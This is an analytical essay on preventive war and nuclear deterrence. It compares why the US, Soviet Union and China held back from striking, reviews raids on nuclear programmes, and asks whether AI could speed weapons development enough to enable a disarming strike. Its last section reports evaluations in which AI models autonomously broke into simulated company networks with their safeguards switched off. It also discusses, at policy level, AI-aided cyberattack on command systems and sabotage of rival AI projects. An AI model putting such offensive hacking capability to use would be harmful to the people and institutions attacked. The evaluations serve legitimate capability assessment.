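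In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, testified at a Senate hearing on American nuclear and space forces. Senators from both parties expressed alarm about Chinese and Russian weapons, and the Republican chairman said the dangers were advancing by "leaps and bounds" (Roll Call, *Senators worry about historically dangerous strategic threats*, 2026). A month later Robert Kadlec, the senior Pentagon official for nuclear deterrence policy, told a House subcommittee that the United States would have to deter two nuclear peers for the first time in its history (*Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec*, 2026). At the time, China had about a sixth as many warheads as the United States.

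The concern about two opponents would remain even if China never reached parity, because American war plans include counterforce and each new Chinese silo may require planners to reassign warheads from other targets. In 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission recommended preparing to load reserve warheads onto existing missiles and putting more short-range nuclear weapons in Asia.

In the example above, a third warhead aimed at each of the 320 silos would reduce the expected number of surviving missiles from about seven to one and bring the attacker's total to 960 warheads. American officials could describe the extra warheads as a way to keep deterring Russia and China at the same time. Chinese planners would see a force that could once again destroy nearly every silo-based missile, and they could respond by loading more silos or preparing to launch on warning.

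## Why these states did not strike: the explanations compared

The United States, the Soviet Union and China each expected its position to get worse, and none of them started a war over it. Their reasons matter for AI. A technology that seemed to make retaliation impossible would be very dangerous if fear of retaliation held them back, and less dangerous if their leaders mainly thought attacking was wrong.

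The table rates how well six explanations fit each case.

| Explanation | United States, 1949–1954 | Soviet Union, early 1980s | China, since the mid-2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Weak in 1950, strong by 1954 | Strong | Strong |
| Doubt that a strike would work | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Moral and democratic norms | Strong for Truman, weaker for Eisenhower | Weak | Weak |
| Exposure of allies | Strong | Little evidence | Hardly applies |
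| Availability of protection | Partial, because protection came late | Strong | Strong |
| Belief that the rival was cautious | Mixed | Contradicted | Little evidence |

### Retaliation and the odds of success

Fear of retaliation is enough to explain why Moscow and Beijing held back, since neither could have destroyed enough of the American arsenal to survive a counterattack. It explains American restraint less well, because in 1950 the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs and few ways to deliver them. By 1954 it had many more, and Eisenhower took the danger seriously.

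The only explanation that fits all three cases well is doubt that a strike would work. In January 1950, Pentagon analysts briefed Truman on the likely results of an all-out bomber attack. According to RAND, they expected 70 to 85 percent of the bombers to reach their targets but only 50 to 70 percent to return. They expected the bombs to destroy between half and two-thirds of the industry near each target.

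Five years later, the same group studied a much larger attack. It predicted 60 million deaths but could not promise that the attack would eliminate the Soviet nuclear force, because American intelligence did not know enough about the airfields to which Soviet bombers would disperse. Eisenhower had already approved the policy rejecting preventive war, so the study did not cause his decision, but it suggests that his doubts were sound.

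RAND points out that the size of the early stockpile was so secret that most opponents of preventive war did not know how weak American forces were. The air force generals who wanted war were among the few who did know. If military weakness had settled the argument, these generals should have been the most cautious people in it. But the decision was the president's, and Truman had seen the figures by 1950, so weakness could still have influenced him.

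### Morality and democracy

RAND calls moral objections the "main impediment" to preventive war in these years. Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at West Point, is more doubtful in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003). He finds that Truman rejected the idea on principle and Eisenhower for practical reasons. Eisenhower was concerned about the Soviet response and the chaos that would follow a victory. He also saw a constitutional obstacle, since Congress could not secretly assemble, debate and vote for a surprise attack.

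Eisenhower's reasons may not have been entirely practical. In January 1956 he considered what to do if he had a month's warning of a Soviet attack. He wrote in his diary that a surprise American strike would be "against our traditions", and only then turned to the problem of Congress.

Most Americans opposed preventive war. In July 1950, 15 percent wanted to declare war on the Soviet Union and 79 percent did not. In August 1954, 13 percent agreed that the country should attack while it still had the advantage in nuclear weapons, and 76 percent disagreed. Yet that October, 64 percent thought a major war was bound to come sooner or later. Many people therefore opposed preventive war even though they accepted its main premise. The pollsters did not ask why, so the answers could reflect moral objections or fear of the consequences.

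Moral arguments could also favour war. The philosopher James Burnham claimed that if war was coming anyway, a sudden blow that saved lives was "morally obligatory".

Silverstone thinks the years of nuclear monopoly never really tested American scruples about preventive war, because a president with no prospect of success had reason enough to hold back. In 1948, the defense secretary and the air force chief of staff recommended a war plan that needed about 100 atomic bombs, but the country had only 50, with 32 bombers to carry them. In a later book, *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), Silverstone gave the norm against preventive war more credit, arguing that it was a decisive restraint in the early Cold War but had lost its power by 2003.

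The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 with the approval of 77 percent of the Senate and 69 percent of the House. The Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005) reports a survey that Silverstone ran a few months after the invasion. In the abstract, 76 percent of respondents agreed that the United States should not attack a state that posed no imminent threat. But when asked about using force against an Iran suspected of developing nuclear weapons, 47 percent were in favour and 43 percent were against. Because opposition to preventive attack weakened this much when the question named an enemy, the principle alone is unlikely to explain why these states did not strike.

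Democratic norms also cannot explain why the Soviet Union and China held back, since neither was a democracy.

### Allies, protection and trust

The exposure of allies mattered greatly to the United States. In July 1950 American officials asked British officials whether to attack the Soviet Union if China entered the Korean War. The British gave no support, and the Americans quickly dropped the idea. The Soviet Union's allies would also have suffered severely in a nuclear war, but there is little sign that this influenced Moscow. China's forces do not depend on bases in allied countries.

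Levy expects leaders to feel less pressure to attack when they can protect themselves in another way. This fits the Soviet Union, which could build Perimeter and mobile missiles, and China, which could build missile trucks and silos. It fits the United States less well, because American bombers were still badly exposed when Truman rejected preventive war in 1950. Spending on protection may also be a result of restraint rather than its cause, since a government that has decided to wait has reason to protect its forces. Most of the American bomber dispersal came after Eisenhower had decided against preventive war.

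Another possible explanation is that leaders trusted their rival to be cautious. The Office of Net Assessment study gives some weight to the diplomat George Kennan's argument that Stalin would take far fewer risks than Hitler had. This helps explain why calls for war never got a serious hearing. But NSC-68 rejected preventive war even though it described the Soviet leaders as driven by a "new fanatic faith". The Soviet leaders of the early 1980s are a clearer counterexample, because they feared a surprise attack enough to start Operation RYAN and still did not strike.

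### Two of the three cases test very little

A first strike on the United States would have been close to suicide for Moscow in 1983, and for Beijing at any time. Almost any theory of how leaders behave predicts they would hold back. Only the United States in the early 1950s had a real choice between a war it could probably have survived and a long, expensive wait.

Giving the Soviet, Chinese and American cases equal weight can greatly overstate the evidence for a theory. Suppose one theory holds that leaders nearly always prefer protection to war, and another that they attack whenever they expect to survive retaliation. Both predict Soviet and Chinese restraint with near certainty, so those cases favour neither. Suppose also that American restraint had a 90 percent chance under the first theory and 45 percent under the second, since even a president willing to attack might have doubted that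 his bombers would succeed. If the theories seemed equally likely beforehand, the American case makes the first twice as likely as the second. Mistakenly giving the other two cases the same weight would make it eight times as likely. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones lead to the same problem.

The comparison also has a selection problem, because all three states protected themselves and none attacked. Explaining when states attack requires cases in which governments struck or came close to striking.

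| Attacker and target | Target's nuclear weapons | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963–1964 | None until October 1964 | Studied an attack, did not strike |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | A small arsenal | Made threats, did not strike |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | None | Bombed a reactor |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | None | Bombed a reactor |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | None | Bombed several nuclear sites |

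### China, 1963 to 1969

President Kennedy expected China to become the main American opponent by the late 1960s, and he thought Mao would sacrifice hundreds of millions of his own people to get his way. In July 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, Kennedy's negotiator in Moscow, that China was years away from becoming a nuclear power and he was not particularly worried. Kennedy disagreed, and told Harriman to find out privately whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. No record shows that Harriman asked Khrushchev about a strike. Three days later Harriman reported that the Soviets had brushed off talk of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons several times.

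The Pentagon then asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to destroy the Chinese facilities with conventional weapons. In December the chiefs answered that this was feasible but recommended considering nuclear weapons for the attack. A State Department planning paper of April 1964 argued against any attack. It argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not justify the political damage, that nobody could be sure of having located all the production sites, and that even a successful raid might delay the first bomb by only a few years.

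In September, with a Chinese test approaching, a Pentagon official argued for a non-nuclear raid on two key installations, which he hoped would set China back two to five years. The official who had written the April paper replied that one raid would not be enough, and that American nuclear superiority would deter China in any case. President Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack but were willing to consider a joint one with the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador did not take up the offer, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

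RAND concludes that the lack of Soviet cooperation was probably the biggest obstacle to a strike. China had no nuclear weapons, so the case suggests that fear of nuclear retaliation is not the only thing that restrains states. Doubts that a strike would succeed, the political damage it would cause, and the belief that the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb explain the decision better. Beliefs about Chinese caution may have mattered too. Kennedy, who thought Mao was reckless, pressed the idea hardest, while several of the officials who advised against it expected China to behave carefully.

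In 1969, after repeated border clashes with China, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react and got no encouragement. China agreed to border talks that autumn, so the Soviet threats may have been partly meant to force it to negotiate.

China's few nuclear weapons did not prevent the threats, though they may have helped prevent an attack. A strike might also have started a land war with an enormous Chinese army, so we cannot tell from this case how much the nuclear weapons contributed.

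### Iraq, Syria and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor, which France had supplied to Iraq for peaceful use under international inspection. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and that "another Holocaust" would have followed. Israel probably had nuclear weapons by then, but Begin was evidently unwilling to rely on them to deter Iraq. Iraq then pursued a bomb with more determination, and was close to having one when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the effort.

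In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because he expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Israel bombed the reactor itself that September, and few leaders condemned the strike. Since Bush and the Israelis faced the same target with much the same odds of success, their different choices probably reflect how much more Israel feared a Syrian bomb.

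Iran was a much harder target than Iraq or Syria. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a chapter by Fuhrmann from about 2012, lists six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy. Fuhrmann thought the chance of success was much lower than in the two earlier cases, and he warned that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz.

Israel attacked anyway on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and struck the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. The raids did not settle the dispute, and by March 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting again.

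Fear of retaliation and doubt about success, two of the explanations that best fit the Cold War cases, did not stop the attacks on Iran in 2025. The attackers knew that Iran could hit back, and they could not be sure of destroying its whole nuclear programme. However, Iran's missiles carried conventional warheads and so could not threaten either attacker with destruction.

### What a larger set of cases shows

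After the Israeli raid on Syria, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began to compile a list of every strike on a nuclear facility since 1941. They explain on Good Authority, a political science website, that they also looked for every known case in which a government seriously considered a strike but decided against it. Those cases help correct for selection bias, because researchers cannot learn why governments refrain by studying only attacks.

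Between 1942 and 2007, states attacked nuclear facilities 16 times, mostly during wars already under way. Fuhrmann's chapter also describes more than half a dozen cases in which one country seriously considered attacking another's facilities but did not. In one case, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but the government called it off at the last minute.

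*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009) found that states were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. Its results challenge the idea that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. The journal version (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) estimated the effect of past violent conflict between the two states at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Other researchers reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same figures, which confirms the arithmetic but does not test the finding on new cases.

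The study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so the retaliation that failed to deter attackers was conventional. The finding is therefore consistent with the view that fear of nuclear retaliation restrained Moscow and Beijing.

Individual cases also fit the statistics imperfectly. Fuhrmann writes that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because the likely military consequences looked too severe, and that Indian officials feared international condemnation. Yet he acknowledges that many factors of this kind were not statistically significant. With so few attacks to study, a factor could matter in several cases without being statistically significant overall.

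Would-be attackers also kept looking for partners. The United States approached the Soviet Union about China, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union approached the United States about South Africa. India planned its raid with Israel, Libya asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to help it bomb the Israeli reactor at Dimona, and Israel sought Bush's help. None of these approaches led to a joint attack, and only Israel attacked on its own. The views of allies and other powers may therefore restrain states more than the American debate of the 1950s suggests, except when leaders think their country's survival is at stake.

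### Hedging against the strong, striking the weak

The cases suggest that threatened states protect themselves against rivals that can retaliate with nuclear weapons but sometimes attack rivals that cannot. No state has yet bombed a nuclear power to take away its arsenal, although officials considered it in Washington in the 1950s and in Moscow in 1969. All the states that suffered preventive raids on their nuclear programmes lacked nuclear weapons at the time.

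*Replication Data for: Unfair fights* summarises a study whose formal model supports the same view. The study concludes that preventive conflict is more likely when the two sides start out very unequal. It also finds that rising states that approach or pass their rivals are not particularly dangerous, although scholars have long thought them especially likely to cause wars. Israel had a large initial advantage over Iraq in 1981, while the Soviet-American rivalry of the 1980s was closer to the case of one state approaching or passing the other.

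A state that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons can be attacked, but that does not make an attack likely. Nobody attacked the nuclear programs of China in 1964, South Africa in the 1970s, Pakistan in the 1980s or North Korea in 1994. When Israel successfully raided Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, it had fought each country before, feared it intensely and needed to hit only one building. Israel had also fought Iran and feared it intensely before attacking in 2025, but it needed to hit more than one building.

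The American debate over the Soviet Union fits this pattern only partly. In 1950 the Soviet Union could barely strike the United States, so if weak nuclear retaliation were enough to prompt an attack, the United States might have gone to war. But the Soviet army could overrun Western Europe, and that threat helped deter an American attack, as Soviet nuclear weapons did later. The ability to impose an unbearable loss seems to protect a state, whether or not the means are nuclear.

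### Where a nuclear power's AI project fits

Nuclear weapons deter attacks on a country's survival much better than they deter smaller attacks, so a data centre in the United States or China may not be safe just because the country has nuclear weapons. Iraq launched Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, and Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities in 2025. Neither attack brought nuclear retaliation, though both took place in wars that had already begun.

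Covert attacks on nuclear programmes provide a closer comparison. *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye* (Horschig) describes a dataset of preventive attacks on them from 1942 to 2023. Assassination was the most common method, followed by airstrikes, sabotage, cyberattacks and, more recently, drones. The number of attacks has risen over time. The attacks were meant to stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons, so they are good evidence that governments will use covert force, but not that governments will use it against a state that already has nuclear weapons.

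Covert sabotage of a nuclear power's AI project probably resembles the attacks that states have been willing to make. A government that answered a ruined training run with nuclear weapons would invite its own destruction, so the attacker could reasonably expect a smaller response. MAIM relies on this kind of action. An open missile attack on the rival's homeland resembles the attacks that states have avoided, because the victim could not be sure what was coming next. Limited attacks, such as a strike on a data centre in a third country, fall between the two. Their risk would depend on whether the victim could tell that the attack was limited, which would be harder if its armed forces used the same computers.

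Leaders who would never attack a rival's missiles might be willing to damage its AI laboratory, so the restraint in the three Cold War and Chinese cases is a poor guide to how states would treat an AI project.

They might also be disappointed with the result. In his thesis *Preventive Attack in the 1990s?*, US Air Force major Prebeck (1993) observed that writers of the early 1960s had assumed preventive war would be nuclear and total, but that with precise conventional weapons it no longer had to be either. He still advised against relying on limited attacks. American bombers had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991 because planners did not know how large it was. He also warned that an attack needs secrecy to succeed, which nearly rules out negotiating first.

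AI projects would make some of these difficulties worse. Israel could set Iraq and Syria back by destroying one reactor in each, but a trained model, unlike a reactor, can be copied to another site. The peacetime raids that delayed nuclear programmes came long before the target had a bomb, when the attacker's legal case was weakest. A state trying to delay a rival's AI would face a similar trade-off, because by the time the danger was clear enough to justify an attack, the model might already exist in several places.

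## Whether protection can be built fast enough against an AI-enabled threat

A state that cannot count on stopping a rival's AI project must rely on protecting its own nuclear forces, which takes time. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all had enough time because the weapons they feared took years to build. Some writers think this is the main reason protection worked. They expect protection to fail for a state that falls far behind in AI, even if that state sees the danger and never considers war.

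### The argument from speed

The essay *superintelligence vs the second strike* makes the argument with a hypothetical case. Suppose the United States had acquired a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. American leaders would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could diversify its forces, and Soviet leaders would have been tempted to attack first. In reality, long-range missiles, hydrogen bombs and multiple warheads arrived one at a time, and each side adapted to them.

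According to the essay, AI is likely to remove this breathing space by automating military research. A government with a large enough lead might gain years or decades of progress in sensors, missiles and interceptors together, so its rival would have to counter many new threats at once.

The early 1950s count somewhat against this argument, because they show that a period of vulnerability, though dangerous, doesn't always lead to war. For several years the Soviet Union had a small, exposed arsenal and could do little to protect it quickly, yet the United States did not attack.

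### Cheaper hardware for an attacker

Pimpale gives a more detailed version that does not require superintelligence. He says a successful disarming strike would need to prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks cost, more than physics, has kept these requirements out of reach. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold.

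Pimpale's evidence comes partly from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. Most of that money pays for office work that AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to production, which mixes engineering with welding, materials and launch operations. Pimpale thinks AI could also make components cheaper. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost a few thousand.

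These figures imply that total costs would fall by a factor of two or three if research and administration became free. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. That might be possible for military products, which are subject to heavy paperwork and security rules, but it is an optimistic estimate.

The size of the saving matters because of the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to offset a weapon with what the other side spent to add it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. He then supposes that the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000, while the missile's stays the same, which reverses the ratio. A tenfold fall would only make the two prices equal, and a state usually needs more than one interceptor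 for each missile. A much richer state could still win at equal prices, but its defence would no longer be cheap.

The most ambitious project is a swarm of interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch. Each one circles the earth and is rarely in the right place, so about 10,000 might be needed to stop a single missile. To stop ten fired together from one submarine would take about 100,000. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer treatment, prices this at about $20 billion:

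100,000 × ($100,000 per interceptor + 1,000 kg × $100 per kg to launch it)

A superpower could easily afford that. But launching a kilogram now costs about $1,600, and the American interceptors proposed in the 1980s would have cost around $1 million each in today's money. At those prices, the total is $250 billion to $310 billion. Much of the expected saving depends on cheap reusable rockets, which a country may or may not have, regardless of progress in AI.

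Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be easiest to carry out. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders might need 15 minutes or more to assess the warning and order a launch. Interceptors would shoot down any missiles that were still launched in response.

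He estimates that a state with a big enough lead in AI would need two to four years to set up surveillance of submarines and three to five years to build missile defence, but he puts the whole effort at two to five years. The two-year figure is hard to accept, because he also says that missile defence makes the plan workable. A total of three to five years is more consistent with the rest of his analysis.

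### How long protection has taken

| Measure | Start | First in use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | 1974 | 1985 | About 11 years |
| Polaris submarine | December 1956 | November 1960 | About 4 years |
| China's three silo fields | March 2020 | Probably 2022 or later | About 3 years, and longer to fill |
| Dispersal and higher alert | Any time | Days to months later | Short, if the forces are ready |

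Perimeter is a poor guide to how fast a state could build protection in an emergency, because the Soviet Union was not working to a deadline. Korobushin also said that the Soviets already had a system for ordering missile launches by 1977. If that was an early version of Perimeter, a cruder backup took about three years to build.

Polaris, the first American missile designed for submarines, shows how quickly a rich country working urgently could protect its deterrent. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the navy brought the schedule forward by accepting a shorter range and by inserting a missile section into an attack submarine it was already building. Four years of work put one submarine on patrol with 16 missiles, and the planned fleet of 41 was not complete until 1967.

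China dug its silos quickly. In 2023 the Pentagon judged that China had probably finished the three fields in 2022. But filling them has taken longer, and most were probably still empty at the end of 2025. China could also use existing missile designs in the silos, whereas the truck-mounted DF-31 took about two decades to develop.

Dispersal can be fast. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Strategic Air Command spread bombers to civilian airfields within days, but it had spent years preparing. Its 15-minute alert, which began in 1957, did not cover a third of the bombers until 1960. A force without spare airfields, trained crews and weapons close at hand could not do the same in a few weeks.

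Governments have also been slow to start. The bomber alert began eight years after the first Soviet atomic test and five years after Wohlstetter's team started warning the air force. Most of that time went to recognizing the problem and agreeing on a response.

### A timing example

Let D be the delay before the threatened state recognizes the danger and acts, B the time it needs to build its protection, and T the time until the rival can strike with confidence. Protection arrives in time if

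D + B < T

Suppose a state takes two years to react to a threat and four more to build missile submarines. If its rival needs ten years to develop the threat, the submarines will be ready four years early. If the rival needs only two years, they will be four years late. Only stopgaps such as dispersal could then help, and the state would have to react in less than two years to have even those in place in time.

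The table reverses the calculation to show how long a state could wait before starting work. It uses rounded build times and an assumed three months for dispersal.

| Measure | Rival ready in 2 years | Rival ready in 5 years | Rival ready in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersal (3 months) | 21 months | 4 years 9 months | 9 years 9 months |
| Silo field (3 years) | Too late | 2 years | 7 years |
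| First missile submarine (4 years) | Too late | 1 year | 6 years |
| Backup command system (10 years) | Too late | Too late | Too late |

If Pimpale's upper estimate of five years is right, a state could build silos in time only if it reacted much faster than the United States did in the 1950s. At his three-year figure for missile defence, a state could not finish a silo field in time even if it started on the first day.

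The state may not have to start from nothing, though. China, for instance, has already dug its silos. Filling the empty ones and sending more missile trucks out of their garrisons would take much less time than building a new force.

T is not fixed either, since each protective step gives the rival something new to overcome. Pimpale describes how this might happen with missile trucks. The defender could cover remote roads with metal mesh to block satellite radar, which he thinks would take a few months. Cameras can see through mesh, so the defender would add cloth. The attacker might then develop satellite lasers that detect exhaust gases, and the defender would need electric trucks or sealed tunnels. By then the defender would have an expensive network of fixed shelters, much like the one the United States considered for the MX.

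A simple model shows who wins such a contest. Suppose the defender needs d months to field each new countermeasure and the attacker needs a months to defeat it, and both start on their next step as soon as a countermeasure is in place. If d is smaller than a, the defender always has something that works. If d is larger, the defender is exposed for a share of the time equal to

(d − a) / d

If d is 12 months and a is 18 months, the defender is never exposed. If AI reduces a to six months, the defender is exposed half the time. If the defender's AI then reduces d to five months, the defender is again never exposed. These numbers are invented, but they show why Pimpale cares more about the difference between the two sides' AI than about how good either side's AI is.

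### The attacker has to build and test too

An attacker cannot shorten its preparations just by thinking faster. Pimpale accepts this and cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up part of a task. If a share s of a project's time goes on work that AI does k times faster, the new duration is the old one multiplied by

(1 − s) + s/k

If design, software and paperwork take up 60 percent of a ten-year weapons programme, AI that did this work ten times faster would cut the programme to 4.6 years. Even infinitely fast AI could not cut it below four years, because the experiments, manufacturing and launches would take as long as before.

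Pimpale's biggest doubt is about mass production. Factories depend on know-how that workers have never written down, so AI has little to learn it from. Producing a hundred thousand reliable interceptors might therefore be much harder than designing a good one. The attacker would also have to find submarines under cloud and sea ice, which block the lasers it hopes to use. Even after the hardware was finished, Fearon's objection that nobody can rehearse the whole strike would still apply.

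The same law is more favourable to the defender. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of digging silos only slightly, because most of that cost is manual labour and materials. Hanging nets over roads and driving trucks out of garrisons require even less research. A state that lags in AI is therefore least disadvantaged in the simplest kinds of protection, but it would be at a much larger disadvantage if it needed quieter submarines or decoys that could fool advanced sensors.

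Some of the attacker's work would also be easy to see. Nobody could hide a vast fleet of orbiting interceptors, and governments object to much smaller systems. China protested when the United States put a missile defence battery in South Korea, partly because the system might help distinguish Chinese warheads from decoys. The Trump administration estimates that Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, would take three years to build. *superintelligence vs the second strike* considers that estimate generous and argues that even three years would leave a rival time to add warheads or sabotage the work.

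Surveillance is easier to disguise than interceptors. Pimpale suggests that a state might secretly fit radar to satellites it presents as a commercial network. The threatened state might react to the visible interceptors without realizing that its rival could already track its submarines.

Part of the surveillance threat doesn't depend on AI. Pimpale thinks a state could already build satellites that track trucks continuously across a whole country, and the United States plans to launch the first of a new series of satellites for tracking moving vehicles in 2028. Russia and China therefore have reason to protect their mobile launchers now, whatever they believe about AI.

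### China, Russia and smaller powers

*superintelligence vs the second strike* reaches different conclusions about different states, assuming that the United States has a large lead.

The essay argues that the United States probably could not disarm China. China has its own AI industry, so it could automate its factories, invent new weapons and use AI advisers to help its leaders resist manipulation. It would only need to keep the result of a first strike uncertain, not match the United States. That uncertainty would give it time to improve its forces, and the improved forces would give it more time. This is the strongest part of the essay, because China has shown that it can build on a large scale in a few years.

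Russia has a much larger arsenal but, according to the essay, almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay predicts that Russia's economy and conventional forces will become obsolete unless a country such as China supplies it with chips and models. Nuclear weapons would then be its only real source of influence, and it might collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did. The essay does not predict a successful strike on Russia.

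This is a different danger from a disarming strike, and survivability investment would do little about it because better submarines cannot keep an economy from falling behind. A state with a big lead could also press for one concession at a time, each too small to justify nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib (2025) similarly argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that an arsenal might still protect a country's own territory after a rival had won the AI race, but would not help it much in wars elsewhere. But Russia would see its decline coming long in advance, and the essay says little about what Russia might do while its arsenal was still intact.

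According to the essay, smaller nuclear powers are much easier to disarm because they have fewer warheads and less varied forces, and most depend more on other countries. North Korea, for example, relies on China for coal and food.

That verdict treats very different countries alike. Britain and France have submarines at sea and a powerful ally with advanced AI. Pimpale points out that China might also have to deal with the British and French arsenals if it attacked the United States. North Korea has no comparable navy, but an attacker would have to consider how China might respond. The essay's argument applies best to a country with a small arsenal, little AI of its own, and no friendly country willing to supply it. Even then, geography and hiding places would matter.

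### If protection would come too late

The fastest ways to preserve a deterrent include some of the most dangerous, such as launch on warning and letting lower-ranking officers fire. Goldstein and Salib imagine a frightened state going further and building a system that would launch its whole arsenal automatically unless someone sent a coded cancellation at regular intervals. The Soviet leadership rejected an automatic system, but it had several years to develop an alternative with a human crew.

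A state might also threaten to explode nuclear weapons on its own soil. Pimpale discusses bombs surrounded with cobalt, which would greatly increase the radioactive fallout. They would be quick to design, and missile defences could not stop them. But most of the fallout would land near the explosion, so the state would do far more harm to its own people than to its enemy, which might make the threat hard to believe.

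A state could instead gain time by sabotaging a rival's AI development. Pimpale guesses that several kinds of cyberattack together might delay it by several months, partly because the rival would have to slow down and improve its security. That would be long enough to disperse an existing force but not to build a new one.

Sabotage also has to happen earlier than protection, because it does little once a rival has trained a capable model. By the time the rival's interceptors and satellites showed that it was preparing for a disarming strike, sabotage might be too late, but the threatened state might still have a few years to protect its arsenal.

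Negotiation has the same problem as sabotage. Pimpale expects the leading state to demand more each year, because it would judge an offer by the power it expected to have later. He thinks the weaker state should accept a treaty early even if the terms look bad, but a government that did not yet feel weak would find that very hard.

### The lead in AI at the end of 2026

Nobody can measure the American lead over China in AI directly, because the most advanced models are secret. The best public evidence comes from comparing closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

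*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. By this measure, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out and 93 days behind a month later, on 3 December, so the figure depends partly on how recently a company has released a model. Using another index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

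The gap is a little wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

A steady lag of this size would not produce Pimpale's scenario. If a Chinese engineer gets the same help from AI six months after an American one, China loses six months on a project that takes either country several years. The lead would have to grow much larger, for example because the best AI was speeding up the development of its successor. Pimpale thinks this is likely, and also expects governments to get better at stopping secrets from leaking between laboratories.

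These comparisons measure the lag in months, which leaves out two important factors. American and Chinese companies may both have better models that they have not released, as Raschka notes. The country with more computing power can also run more copies of a model, so two states with equally good AI might get very different amounts of work from it.

The figures cast doubt on Pimpale's assumption that Russia will depend on open-weight models several years behind the best. Anyone can now download a model about three months behind. Russia would still need the chips to run it on a large scale, and it would have to trust foreign software in military work. Chinese companies might also stop publishing their best models if their government came to see them as military assets.

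### Hacking a simulated network

AI's most visible progress towards a capability an attacker could use has been in hacking. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. By December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two OpenAI models broke into a much better protected one in every completed run. The models had no human help, and the designers had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in.

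Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping with attacks. Those safeguards matter for judging the public version, but they should not reassure a nuclear state, because a government with its own copy of such a model could switch them off too.

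A nuclear command system is a much harder target. Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, although the systems that carry launch orders might be vulnerable. An attacker would first need a way into equipment with no ordinary internet connection, perhaps through a supplier or an insider, and would then have to defeat the separate backup networks that Winter-Levy described. Breaking into one company network, even a well-protected one, tests only some of these steps.

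The attacker would also have to stay hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found little progress in evasion, where Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent. Astra could find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but its attacks failed against fully hardened ones.

Even a perfect score in a test gives less confidence than it seems to. If a model's true chance of success were 78 percent, it would still succeed 12 times in a row about 5 percent of the time:

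0.78^12 ≈ 0.05

Twelve successes cannot rule out a failure rate of around one in five on the same network. A leader planning a nuclear attack would need far better odds than that, and on a network the model had never seen.

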